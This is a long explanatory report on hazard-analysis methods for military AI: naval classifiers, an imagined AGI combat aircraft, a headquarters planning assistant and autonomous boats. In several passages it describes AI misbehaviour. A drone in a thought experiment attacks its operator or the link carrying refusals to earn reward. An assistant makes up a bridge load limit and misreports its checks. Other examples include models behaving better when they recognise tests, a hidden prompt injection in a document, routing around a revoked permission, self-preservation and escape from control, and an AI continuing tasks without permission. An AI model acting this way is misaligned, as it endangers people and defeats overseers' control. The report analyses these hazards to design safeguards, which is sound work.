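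The wrong label is one cause of these deaths, and the commander's mistaken belief about what information the classifier uses is another. Analysts would then look for the sources of that belief. The display may show one word without naming the sensor behind it. The training course may have called the product a "threat assessment system", or a similar display on the commander's last ship may have combined radar, radio and camera. Each source suggests a remedy, such as a label that reads "looks hostile, camera only".

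The commander could also misread an accuracy figure. If he knows that the classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile boats and 99 per cent of neutral boats, he may assume that a boat labelled "hostile" is 99 per cent certain to be hostile. But if only 2 boats in 1,000 are hostile, the classifier will label about 2 hostile boats and 10 neutral ones "hostile", so the label is right only about 17 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate would raise this to only about 29 per cent. The classifier's test results don't show how rare hostile boats are, so the commander needs to be told.

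Analysts also have to consider correct commands that are not properly carried out. For example, a gunner might not hear the commander's ceasefire order over the gun. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of AI systems, treats such failures as a separate class of scenario.

STPA has limits with trained components. Normally, an analyst can inspect a controller's algorithm and find the faulty rule. For the ship's classifier, the analyst can write "labels a fishing boat hostile" but can't determine by inspection which fishing boats it will mislabel. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, says that engineers have to reinterpret STPA's steps for trained neural networks. It also describes STPA as a worst-case analysis, so a scenario it lists may be likely or almost impossible.

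The work is also slow. Ten commands and four types of unsafe action give 40 entries. If each needs checking in five situations, such as fog or a crowded harbour, that makes 200 checks. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says the process is labour-intensive and needs experts, which is one reason engineers mainly use it in fields such as aviation.

### Safety of the intended functionality

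Two people died when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in September 1993, although nothing had broken and the software worked as its designers had specified. The software prevented the pilots from slowing the aircraft down until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. According to slides by Thomas (2018), this required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

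According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers long focused on failures and implicitly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. The rise of autonomous vehicles made that assumption explicit. Engineers call the resulting field safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the car industry has had an international standard for it, ISO 21448, since 2022.

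SOTIF matters for trained components because they can cause harm without any fault in the usual sense. When the ship's classifier labels a fishing boat "hostile", the model is doing the calculation it learned in training, with no loose wire or coding error.

Engineers who use SOTIF sort the situations a system may meet by whether they know about them and whether the system is safe in them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
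|---|---|---|
| Known | Fishing boats on a calm sea by day, which the classifier labelled correctly in trials | Boats with the sun behind them, which trials showed it often labels "hostile" |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar type of ferry that it would happen to label correctly | A boat with stacked fishing rods that it would take for a gun |

(Only an outsider could fill in the bottom row. Once the engineers think of the fishing rods, that situation becomes a known one.)

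Engineers aim to shrink both unsafe boxes. They shrink the known one by changing the design or restricting its use. For example, they could fit a filter for low sun, or block cues when the camera points towards the sun. They shrink the unknown one by searching for unsafe cases with sea trials, simulations and interviews with sailors, until they can argue that what remains is rare enough to accept. STPA can suggest where to look.

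In 1953 I. J. Good published a statistical rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often new kinds of observation will occur. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of past observations whose kind has occurred exactly once. Suppose the crew records 2,000 encounters and sorts them by boat type, light and weather, and that 40 of these combinations occur only once. About 40 in 2,000 future encounters, or 2 per cent, will then involve a combination nobody has recorded, which is about one a day if the ship meets 50 boats a day.

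Most of these new encounters may be harmless. The figure also depends on how finely the crew sorts its records, and it could leave out the fishing rods if nobody recorded deck cargo. It applies only while the ship stays in similar waters, since distribution shift would bring more new cases. An enemy who wants to look unfamiliar will not appear at the rate the rule predicts.

### AMLAS and the naval evaluation

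AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety argument about a trained component. It does not find hazards, so engineers start with those found by other methods and then gather evidence in six stages.

Engineers first set out what the component contributes to the safety of the whole system. On the patrol ship, they might start with the rule that the gun must not turn towards civilian boats. They then turn this into a requirement that a developer can test, for example that the classifier labels at least 999 in 1,000 fishing boats "neutral" by day at 500 to 2,000 metres. In the third stage, they have to show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so a collection with no boats photographed against the sun would need an explanation or more photographs.

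The remaining stages cover training, verification and deployment. The developers record why they chose a particular kind of model and how they tuned it. Engineers then test the model on images the developers did not use, and finally check it on the ship with the real camera and gun. By the 3/n bound, the model must handle about 3,000 independent fishing boats without an error to provide evidence that it meets the 999-in-1,000 requirement.

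An engineer who cannot read the rule for turning the gun can therefore use AMLAS to examine the data that shaped it, the choices made in training and the errors in independent tests. This evidence is weaker in one respect than code analysis, which may reveal an error that no test has triggered. A reviewer who finds a gap in the training data may still not know what the model will do there.

The naval manufacturer Thales UK has tried to combine these methods in a framework for assuring trained software for ships' cameras and infrared sensors. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), presented at a defence technology conference in April, describes the work. The framework follows AMLAS and requires stronger assurance when people have less direct control. It uses STPA to find hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF to find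 hazards from unsuitable environments.

STPA also covers accidents without a malfunction, so that division of labour, though convenient, understates its scope. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a control loop can produce an unsafe command even when every component in it operates properly. The commander who misread the label is an example, and a team that used STPA only for malfunctions might overlook him.

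Murali also lists built-in protections such as health monitoring and watchdogs. A watchdog is a simple device that raises an alarm or restarts a program that has stopped responding. It would catch a frozen classifier on the patrol ship, which could otherwise leave an old label on the screen. A classifier that mistakes a fishing boat for an attack boat still responds on time, so the watchdog would not detect the error.

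The conference summary gives no error rates and does not list the hazards found. It is good evidence that a major supplier considers the methods compatible, but it does not show how many hazards they miss.

### Whether trained components defeat the methods

| Method | What it finds on the patrol ship | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard analysis | The four labelling failures and their worst outcomes | When they will occur; harm that follows a correct label |
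| Software control categories | How much control the classifier has and how much work it needs | New hazards; a way to do the code analysis for a trained model |
| Subsystem hazard analysis | Causes inside the system, such as lost camera frames | Hazards that arise between the crew and the system |
| STPA | Unsafe commands and mistaken beliefs, including the commander's | How likely each is; which boats the classifier will get wrong |
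| SOTIF | Conditions in which a working classifier is unsafe, such as low sun | Conditions that nobody has thought of or met |
| AMLAS | Gaps in the data, training and testing | Hazards that nobody brought to it |

One possible answer is that trained components make only the numbers in a hazard analysis unreliable. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. In the ship's fault tree, firing on a neutral boat requires two events: the classifier labels the boat "hostile", and the commander fails to notice the mistake. If the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of neutral boats this way and the commander misses 10 per cent of those mistakes, the ship fires on one neutral boat in 1,000.

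Without good evidence about the classifier, a cautious engineer assumes that it is always wrong, and the result rises to one in ten, though the diagram stays the same. Even the assumption that the commander misses only 10 per cent of the classifier's mistakes is doubtful, because the boats that fool the classifier may also fool a commander who looks at the same camera picture. If the classifier is wrong about one neutral boat in 100 and he misses half of those mistakes, the ship fires on one neutral boat in 200.

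The Department of Defense had given up on historical failure rates for software by 2012, when it issued the current standard. The standard relies instead on control categories and the work they require. The most demanding part of that work is the analysis of code, which is ineffective for trained components. The problem therefore extends beyond estimating failure rates to the method that engineers adopted because they had no such estimates.

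Trained classifiers have one advantage over ordinary software, because engineers can bound their failure rates with trials. This is difficult for a complex program with no natural sample of test cases. The bound may be better than anything the engineers have for the software that aims the gun, as long as the ship stays in the conditions they tested.

The methods for finding hazards are less affected, because neither the functional analysis nor the four types of unsafe control action depMends on how the classifier works. Engineers can use them to establish that a wrong "hostile" label is dangerous, that it is worse when the commander misunderstands where the label came from, and that an independent radar check would help. But only tests or experience can reveal that this particular classifier will mistake fishing rods for a gun.

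Designers can tolerate this gap if the ship is safe even when the classifier mislabels a boat. With a thermal camera, a radar alarm and a commander with time to use both, it matters much less which boats the classifier gets wrong. The gap is most serious when there is no time for other checks. A boat that appears from behind a headland 300 metres away at 40 knots reaches the ship in about 15 seconds, but the commander needs 20 to decide. The navy then has to either accept that the gun will sometimes fire too late or let the software fire without him. The second option moves the software out of category 3, so it again needs the code analysis that nobody can do.

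## Can the hazards of a general system be listed in advance?

Engineers could begin analysing the patrol ship because they knew what its classifier was for and could ask what would happen if it did that job badly. They cannot start this way with a general-purpose model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most risk management standards for AI predate today's most advanced general-purpose systems and address narrow AI. The paper adds that the newer systems amplify existing risks and pose new kinds of challenges.

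Some specialists argue that no list of hazards can be complete for a system that may attempt any task. Others argue that engineers can list the losses they want to prevent and the ways people control the system, even if they can't list everything the system might do. Researchers have tried to list the hazards of a system far more general than any that exists.

### An imagined combat aircraft

In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for the risks of an uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI. They specialise in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. No such aircraft exists, so they applied two methods to an imagined future in which one does.

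The first is work domain analysis, which maps a system on five levels. From top to bottom, these are the system's purposes, the values by which people judge its performance, its functions, its processes and its physical objects. Lines connect each entry, or node, to those it supports and those it depends on. For the aircraft, one path down the map might run from "protect friendly troops" through "avoid civilian deaths", "identify targets" and "compare radar echoes" to the radar itself. In the broken-nodes version of the method, analysts ask what would happen if each node failed.

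Breaking the radar node leaves the aircraft unable to see, which is an ordinary equipment failure. If "avoid civilian deaths" is broken instead, every component still works and the aircraft still attacks its targets, but it no longer spares the people near them. An engineer working through a parts list won't find this hazard, because the list doesn't include values. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, had earlier analysed a similar aircraft using only broken nodes. They concluded that the most critical risks came from an AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

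The second method maps a system as three networks: the people and machines that communicate, the tasks they carry out, and the information they use. Analysts then break each link and ask what happens if the information does not get through. Stanton and Harvey (2016), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, proposed this broken-links approach as an alternative to risk assessments based on lists of human errors. They demonstrated it on a Royal Navy training exercise in which a frigate's crew must detect a low-flying Hawk jet that imitates a sea-skimming missile.

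Analysts can assume that a link fails without knowing why it would. If a lookout sees the jet but the operations room never hears of it, the ship is in the same danger whether his headset failed or he used the wrong word. On the AGI aircraft, one link would carry the operator's order to abort an attack. An enemy might jam that link, or the aircraft might receive the order and continue the attack. Analysts can record "the abort order has no effect" as a hazard before anyone knows whether an AGI would ever ignore such an order.

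The study's abstract lists five categories of risk without examples. The examples in the table are invented, and the meaning of "over-control" is the least certain of the five.

| Category | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The aircraft mistakes a bus for a missile launcher |
| Goal alignment | Told to destroy as many air-defence sites as possible, it attacks one beside a hospital |
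| Super-intelligence | It adopts a plan that its commanders can't follow, so they can't tell whether to stop it |
| Over-control | It starts to direct nearby crewed aircraft, and their pilots can't overrule it |
| Enfeeblement | After years of relying on it, the squadron has nobody who can plan a strike |

Salmon and colleagues say that conventional safety management has never encountered two of these categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence. They think existing defence design processes can handle most of the sub-optimal performance risks. For the other risks, they propose new controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system around it. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a University of the Sunshine Coast page about the group's research, lists morals and decision rules as possible controls inside the AGI, and regulation, codes of practice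 and monitoring as possible controls in the wider system.

Their confidence about sub-optimal performance looks too high for trained systems. Mistaking a bus for a missile launcher is a familiar type of error, but the US Navy's study of package-carrying robots suggests that engineers could not complete the most demanding safety tasks for software that makes such errors.

The claim about precedent is easier to defend if "conventional safety management" means the procedures engineers use for equipment, because commanders have long known about misaligned goals. In Vietnam, for example, American headquarters judged units partly by the number of enemy dead, and some units inflated their counts. Super-intelligence also has a partial precedent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people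 who are collectively more intelligent than the executive. The same paper cautions that an AI may differ from such an organisation in its speed, how hard it pursues a goal and the scale on which it could deceive people.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 a story about goal alignment, in which an AI-enabled drone attacked its human operator, spread far beyond the air force. A later correction described the story as a thought experiment, and no drone, simulated or real, is known to have done this. Willison (2023) reproduced the original account, from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. In that account, a simulated drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and the operator approved or refused each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it treated the refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

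The reasoning behind it is still reasonably sound. Suppose training gives the drone 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying. The operator refuses three of every ten attacks, so an obedient drone earns 70 points from ten sites, while one that silences the operator earns 100. Training reinforces whatever earns more points, so it will reinforce silencing the operator if the drone ever happens to do so.

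In the full version of the story, the trainers then penalise the drone for killing the operator, and it destroys the communication tower that carries his commands. An engineer who forbids one behaviour at a time would next have to protect the tower, then the relay aircraft, then the power supply. Listing the broken link, "a refusal does not reach the drone", covers all of these. The remedy might be to keep the drone's weapons locked until it receives an approval that it can't forge. The drone would then earn nothing by cutting the link, because no approvals would arrive.

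This supports the view that engineers can list hazards without predicting behaviour, but only hazards that someone has thought of. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applied broken links to an imagined AGI that manages road transport and identified 363 risks to the system's stated goals. It also identified risks outside those goals, including the AGI acting to preserve itself or removing itself from human control, so the method can evidently find unusual hazards as well as routine ones. But the analysts may have missed some risks, and nobody can check their list, or the list for the aircraft, against a record of accidents.

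Wildlife biologists estimate how many animals a count has missed by comparing two counts, and software engineers have borrowed the technique for code inspections. Two teams could do the same with hazards. If one team lists 60, the other lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all hazards, the total is about 100. Together the teams have found 80 different hazards, so about 20 are missing. The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss the ones that are hardest to imagine, so the true number missing is probably higher.

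### How an officer loses control of a planning assistant

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025, presents a framework for people who run AI systems now as well as those who worry about future ones. Under this framework, people lose control whenever a system operates outside its safe limits and their commands fail to prevent it. This includes dramatic cases, such as an AI that escapes from its developer, and ordinary ones, such as a supervisor who gradually stops supervising.

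The framework applies STPA to the simplest control loop that contains an AI: a person controlling a process that includes the AI. It covers the properties of AI that could make each part of the loop fail. For instance, the person's rules may be inadequate because AI has developed faster than regulation, or the person may be too slow because the AI processes information faster.

The result is a table of prompts for engineers to read during the last step of STPA, when they look for the causes of each unsafe command. One row describes an AI whose goals differ from the ones its designer intended. Such an AI obeys only commands that don't interfere with its own goals, so the kill switch may not work. The paper also arranges the same information in the opposite order, from properties of AI to their effects, for people who write rules about AI.

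For example, an engineer might apply the prompts to a headquarters planning assistant that is built on a general-purpose model and can read road and bridge records, draft movement orders and publish them to units. The loss to prevent is soldiers dying when a bridge collapses under a convoy. The limit is that no convoy may cross a bridge unless engineers have surveyed it and confirmed that it can carry the convoy's heaviest vehicle. The unsafe control action is the officer in charge failing to stop the assistant from publishing an order that breaks this limit.

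| Part of the loop | What happens | Property of the AI that contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The officer asks for routes for 12 convoys by 18:00 and does not mention unsurveyed bridges | It may satisfy the words of a request and miss its purpose |
| Process | One route needs a bridge with no survey; the assistant enters 60 tonnes, the limit of a similar bridge nearby | It can act to complete a task despite missing information |
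| Feedback | The assistant reports that all 12 routes are complete and all bridge limits checked | It can describe its own work inaccurately |
| Officer's belief | The officer thinks engineers have surveyed every bridge | Its false statements read like its true ones |
| Missing command | The officer lets the assistant publish the orders four minutes later | It works much faster than the officer can check |

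The officer would take about 15 minutes to check each route, or three hours to check all 12. According to the framework, commands that come too late or last for the wrong time will probably be especially hard to prevent because of this difference in speed.

There is a possible safeguard for each row. The publishing software could reject any order that includes a bridge without a signed survey. The officer's screen could show survey dates taken directly from the engineers' records, so the feedback doesn't depend on the assistant's account of its own work. The stop button could cancel the assistant's permission to publish, instead of sending it a request to stop.

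These safeguards work whatever made the assistant enter 60 tonnes, whether it was a hallucination, a hidden instruction in a document, or the pressure of the deadline in the request. An engineer could never list every reason a language model might produce a wrong number, but the number can kill someone only if it gets into an order and the order is issued.

The framework is narrow for a subject as broad as loss of control. It leaves out groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, AI systems that supervise other processes, and people who deliberately subvert control. If the planning assistant sends its routes to a second agent that allocates fuel, the pair falls outside the loop that the paper analysed. The paper does not compare the framework with alternatives, though it cites earlier work by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods may miss.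 It also states that its authors know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee a complete list.

### Adversarial testing and capability evaluation

Engineers also find hazards by experiment. In adversarial testing, people or other programs try to make a model behave harmfully. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks to find out what it can do, including things its owner would prefer it couldn't do.

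An adversarial tester of the planning assistant might delete a bridge survey, bring the deadline forward and hide an instruction in an engineer's report for any AI to treat all bridges as sound. If the assistant then publishes a false load limit, the tester has shown that the failure is possible. The team can record the documents, the request and the model version in the hazard log, repeat the test and start looking for the cause.

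The result does not show how often the failure would occur in ordinary work, because the tester was looking for it. If 8 of 400 attacks succeed, the 2 per cent success rate depends on the testers' skill as well as the model's weakness. It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A developer can train the model to ignore that hidden sentence, but the same instruction in different words may still succeed.

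A capability evaluation could test one of the safeguards by taking away the assistant's permission to publish and checking whether it can still get an order out by another route, such as a clerk's account. If it succeeds, removing the permission is not enough. A failure would not prove that the assistant lacks the ability, since a better prompt, more time or another software tool might have changed the result.

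A clean set of test results is weaker evidence for a general-purpose model than for a classifier, because users will give the model kinds of task that testers did not list. If testers sort the work of an office platform into 200 kinds of task and test each kind 100 times without a failure, they will have run 20,000 tests, but by the 3/n bound the failure rate for any one kind could still be about 3 per cent. If two million users each set the platform one task a day, and 5 per cent of those tasks belong to none of the 200 kinds, the platform will receive 100,000 tasks a day of kinds that were never tested.

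A more awkward problem is that the model may behave differently when it is being tested. In a simpler case, American regulators accused Volkswagen in 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded caution in situations that look like tests.

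Suppose the planning assistant breaks a safety limit in 2 per cent of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, a team that ran 150 tests would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.98^150). Suppose instead that it recognises four in five of the tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate across all the tests falls to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of seeing no failures rises to 55 per cent (0.996^150). If it recognises every test, the team will not find the problem however many tests it runs. The 3/n bound still holds, but only for tasks that the model takes to be tests.

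Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from real ones, though not as well as people could. A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Still, a headquarters would be wise to make its tests hard to recognise, for example by replaying real requests with one survey removed. It could also run such tests during the assistant's daily work, with the orders blocked before they reach any unit.

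Testing is still useful because a team can act on a failed test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, even if it knows nothing about the tests it didn't run.

### What a list can contain

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, such as every sentence a planning assistant might produce or every series of steps it might take. But it is possible to list the kinds of loss that could result, because such a model adds no new kind of harm to those in the American definition of a mishap.

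However, a list of losses is too general to be of much use. Anyone can make a hazard list complete by making it vague. For example, "the assistant causes harm" covers everything. An entry is useful when an engineer can tell from it where to put a safeguard. "An order sends a convoy over an unsurveyed bridge" is useful because it shows that the safeguard belongs in the software that publishes orders. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can make a list specific enough for choosing safeguards without leaving out anything important.

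An experiment with robots suggests that the hazards of a general system can sometimes be listed in advance. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024) studies a swarm of 20 small robots that a university team is developing to store and fetch belongings in a public cloakroom. The robots react to one another, so the swarm can behave in ways that nobody programmed. An earlier risk analysis still identified the possibility that robots would gather in front of a fire exit and block it. To identify this hazard, the analysts needed to know that the exit had to stay clear, but not how the robots would come to block it.

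But the robots can only move around a room. The length of the list for a general-purpose model depends on what people allow it to do. If the planning assistant has four permissions, the four types of unsafe control action give 16 entries. A fifth permission, to send messages to anyone in the headquarters, would add more than another four. A message can lead a person or another agent to do almost anything, so the team would have to extend its diagram to everyone who might receive one. The claim that engineers can list control loops is sound for an assistant with a few fixed permissions, but much weaker for one that can reach people and systems outside the diagram.

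Someone also has to draw the diagram, and one analyst spending a day on each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil would need about 450 years. The platform's operators could instead analyse the permissions that many agents share, such as sending messages or changing records, and fully analyse only the agents that combine dangerous permissions. They would miss some hazards that depend on a particular use, such as the unsurveyed bridge.

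Even a good entry may lack a probability. For an AGI aircraft that ignores an abort order, choosing between "Improbable" and "Occasional" would be close to guessing. Winter and colleagues recommend judging plausibility instead, which combines an event's likelihood with the strength of the knowledge behind the estimate. A team could then distinguish a "Remote" rating based on 3,000 trials from one based on an afternoon's discussion. A programme manager would still have to decide whether to accept the risk, but could see where more testing would help.

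### From AGI to the models of 2026

The AGI these researchers have in mind differs greatly from current language models. The University of the Sunshine Coast describes systems that could perform every intellectual task that people can, improve themselves, and have their own thoughts, worries and feelings. A model can be general-purpose without any of these properties. Current combat aircraft also differ greatly from the one the researchers imagine. The Air and Space Power Centre (2025), part of the Australian air force, describes collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed type now meant to fly alongside crewed ones, as semi-autonomous systems designed to team with people rather than replace them.

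Even so, several of the five categories apply to current models. Hallucinated load limits are a form of sub-optimal performance. Goal alignment has become a practical problem since the study appeared, because GPT-6.1 Astra continued with tasks without asking for permission. It is now hard to claim that nobody has encountered this risk, although conventional safety management may still lack an established way to handle it. Over-control could arise wherever an assistant can change records or orders that people are supposed to decide on.

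A planning assistant has no real equivalent of super-intelligence. An officer who can't check 12 routes in four minutes could follow every step if given an afternoon. The loss-of-control framework is more useful here than the aircraft study, because differences in speed and breadth of knowledge are enough for its prompts to apply. Whether the framework would also work for AGI is, in its authors' words, "an open question", and they acknowledge that no evidence on this can exist yet.

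The aircraft study can therefore help in choosing questions about a current model, but not in estimating how likely any answer is. Its categories came from an analysis of a system that nobody has built, and it gives no failure rates for them. Some of the questions are easy to answer for a real assistant. For example, a headquarters could test for enfeeblement by switching the assistant off for a day and checking whether its staff can still route 12 convoys by hand.

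## Naval systems: how the sea changes the hazards

The nearest person who could take over an uncrewed ship may be hundreds of kilometres away, whereas staff who lose their planning assistant for a day can still route convoys by hand if they know the roads and have maps. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, point out that older ways of showing that a ship is safe either assume that its systems behave the same way every time or rely heavily on people to reduce the risk. An uncrewed ship with trained software may meet neither condition.

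A crew also does small jobs that no designer wrote down. Sailors wipe salt off a camera, smell an overheating bearing and cut a fishing net from a propeller. Without a crew, each of these jobs needs a machine or goes undone.

### Conditions at sea

Warships share the water with ferries, tankers and fishing boats, and a navy can seldom clear civilians out of a strait. Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). But many small boats carry no transmitter, warships often turn theirs off, and receivers can't verify the messages. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in port in Odesa. Software that treated those tracks as accurate would have wrongly reported a provocation.

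An enemy can also imitate the satellite signals a ship uses to calculate its position, which is called spoofing. Suppose a ship is in the middle of a channel 400 metres wide, and a false signal shifts its apparent position 300 metres east. The autopilot, which is working correctly, steers 300 metres west to get back to the middle. The ship is now 100 metres outside the channel, though its chart display puts it in the centre. An officer on the bridge might notice that the buoys are on the wrong side, but an uncrewed ship needs a second source of position, such as radar or a depth sounder, and software that compares the two.

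Ships are often out of contact for long periods. Satellite links fail, and a warship may stop transmitting on purpose because an enemy can locate a transmitter. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 670 kilometres in a day without contact. The designers of an uncrewed ship have to decide in advance whether it should carry on, turn back or stop when the link drops. Stopping is often a good default for a truck, but a stopped ship drifts, and other vessels may run into it.

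Heavy ships are slow to stop. International manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its length after the engine goes full astern, which is three kilometres for a ship of 200 metres. A small boat stops much sooner, but at 30 knots it covers about 150 metres in ten seconds, so a remote operator who needs ten seconds to react would be too late to avoid an obstacle 100 metres ahead.

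The collision regulations of 1972, which bind warships as well as merchant ships, are only partly suited to software. A programmer can code the rule that when the paths of two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way and the other must hold its course and speed. But the vessel holding its course may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other isn't giving way, and must do so once the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. The regulations don't define either point in metres or seconds. They also require a "safe speed" and ordinary good seamanship without giving numbers. A developer has to invent the numbers or train a model on examples, and Barker and colleagues warn that such perception and decision software can vary significantly with its training data, the weather and unexpected objects.

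### Drone boats off California

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats within a few weeks. Reuters, which spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme, described the accidents that August as part of a series of setbacks.

The first incident happened on 23 June, when an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water but was unhurt. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the acceleration to a person who sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

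In July, a drone boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it at high speed from starboard, rode over its foredeck and apparently continued on its course. The boats came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. Based on the video, The Maritime Executive reported that the stalled boat appeared to be Saronic's and the other BlackSea's GARC, a fast combat boat.

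One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. The table lists this account separately from the more specific details.

| Kind of cause | Towing accident, June | Collision, July |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A failure, with no details (unnamed person) | One boat stalled and officials were trying to fix a glitch |
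| Communication | Breakdowns between onboard systems and external autonomy software (unnamed person) | The same (unnamed person) |
| Operators | Somebody started the engine by mistake | An error, with no details (unnamed person) |

The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Toby Magsig, an L3Harris executive, said the company stood behind the product's safety. The pause does not prove that L3Harris software caused either accident, and Reuters does not say that the boats involved were running it.

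The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril had failed in another Navy test off California that May. According to the newspaper, the boats rejected their instructions and went idle as a fail-safe, which made them a danger to other vessels in the exercise, and sailors warned of a possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

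None of this shows that a trained model was at fault, since ordinary code can also stall a boat or lose a message. Even the July collision may not have involved a failure to detect an obstacle. The GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, and neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive reports which mode the moving boat was in. If a person was steering it, the collision is evidence about remote control rather than AI.

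The accidents are better evidence of what happens when nobody is aboard. A sailor on the stalled boat could have sounded a horn or hoisted two black balls, the daytime signal for a vessel that can't manoeuvre. A sailor on the towed boat could have pulled back the throttle. A switch that disconnects the engine from all commands during a tow could replace that sailor. The switch would work equally well against an operator's accidental input, a software fault and a garbled message.

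Nobody was hurt in either accident, but MIL-STD-882E grades severity by the mishap that could occur. The captain could have drowned, so the towing hazard was Catastrophic. The Navy's boats may cost as much as a few million dollars each, so losing one could be Critical even if nobody were hurt.

The Pentagon described its drone tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", and it is better to discover a stalling boat in a trial than in a war. But BlackSea had already delivered more than 100 GARCs by then, according to The Maritime Executive, so each fault that engineers found in trials could mean changing boats the Navy already had.

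### Ships in a degraded state

Conditions that are acceptable for a ship as a whole can exceed the limits of one of its systems. *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), a study from two Korean maritime institutes, examines this problem. It uses terms from a code for autonomous ships that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, was then drafting.

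In the draft code, a ship's operational envelope is the set of conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. Each system aboard has its own operational design domain, which corresponds to what other engineers call its operating conditions. If a system is outside its domain but the ship is still within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers planned.

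For example, a ship's camera software might need visibility of at least two kilometres. When fog cuts visibility to 500 metres, the camera is outside its domain, but the ship may continue slowly on radar in a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship is outside its envelope, and its fallback might be to anchor or hold position and call for help.

Degraded states may be common even if each system looks reliable. If a ship has 20 systems and each is within its domain 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are within their domains only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). The ship would spend nearly a fifth of its time in a degraded state.

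Common-cause failures make spare equipment less useful than it seems. Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor are each out of action 5 per cent of the time. The ship loses both for about 22 hours a year if the outages are independent, but for 438 hours if thick fog causes every outage and always blinds both sensors.

The Korean team applied STPA to the ship, its remote operations centre and the people in it. With help from expert workshops, they identified ten hazards, then looked for unsafe control actions and how each could lead to a loss.

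| Area | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 8 | 21 |
| Propulsion | 6 | 20 |
| Sensors | 5 | 17 |
| Connectivity | 6 | 17 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 7 |
| Human interaction | 4 | 10 |

(The study gives a total of 31 unsafe control actions, but its six areas add up to 32. The 92 scenarios add up correctly.)

One unsafe control action is failing to start the ship's backup propulsion when the main propulsion fails. The ship may then drift into heavy traffic or towards shallow water. The study appeared in the same month as the collision off California, which also began when a boat stopped among moving vessels. The analysts drew on past accidents at sea, expert advice and published research, and had evidently foreseen that kind of accident. They could not have found the glitch that stopped the boat, because their model ship has no software to inspect.

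Human interaction accounts for only 10 of the 92 scenarios, while human error reportedly contributed to both accidents in California. These findings are compatible because the analysts counted how many scenarios they identified, not how often each one occurs. The team still names loss of situational awareness, differences in what each party knows, and delayed commands among the main risk factors.

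Those factors reinforce each other when a link is poor. An operator ashore may be looking at a picture from before the fog arrived and order a speed suited to clear weather. Barker and colleagues expect most autonomous vessels to mix remote control with autonomy in the near term, even within one voyage. At each switch, the operator may believe that the software is steering when it is waiting for commands.

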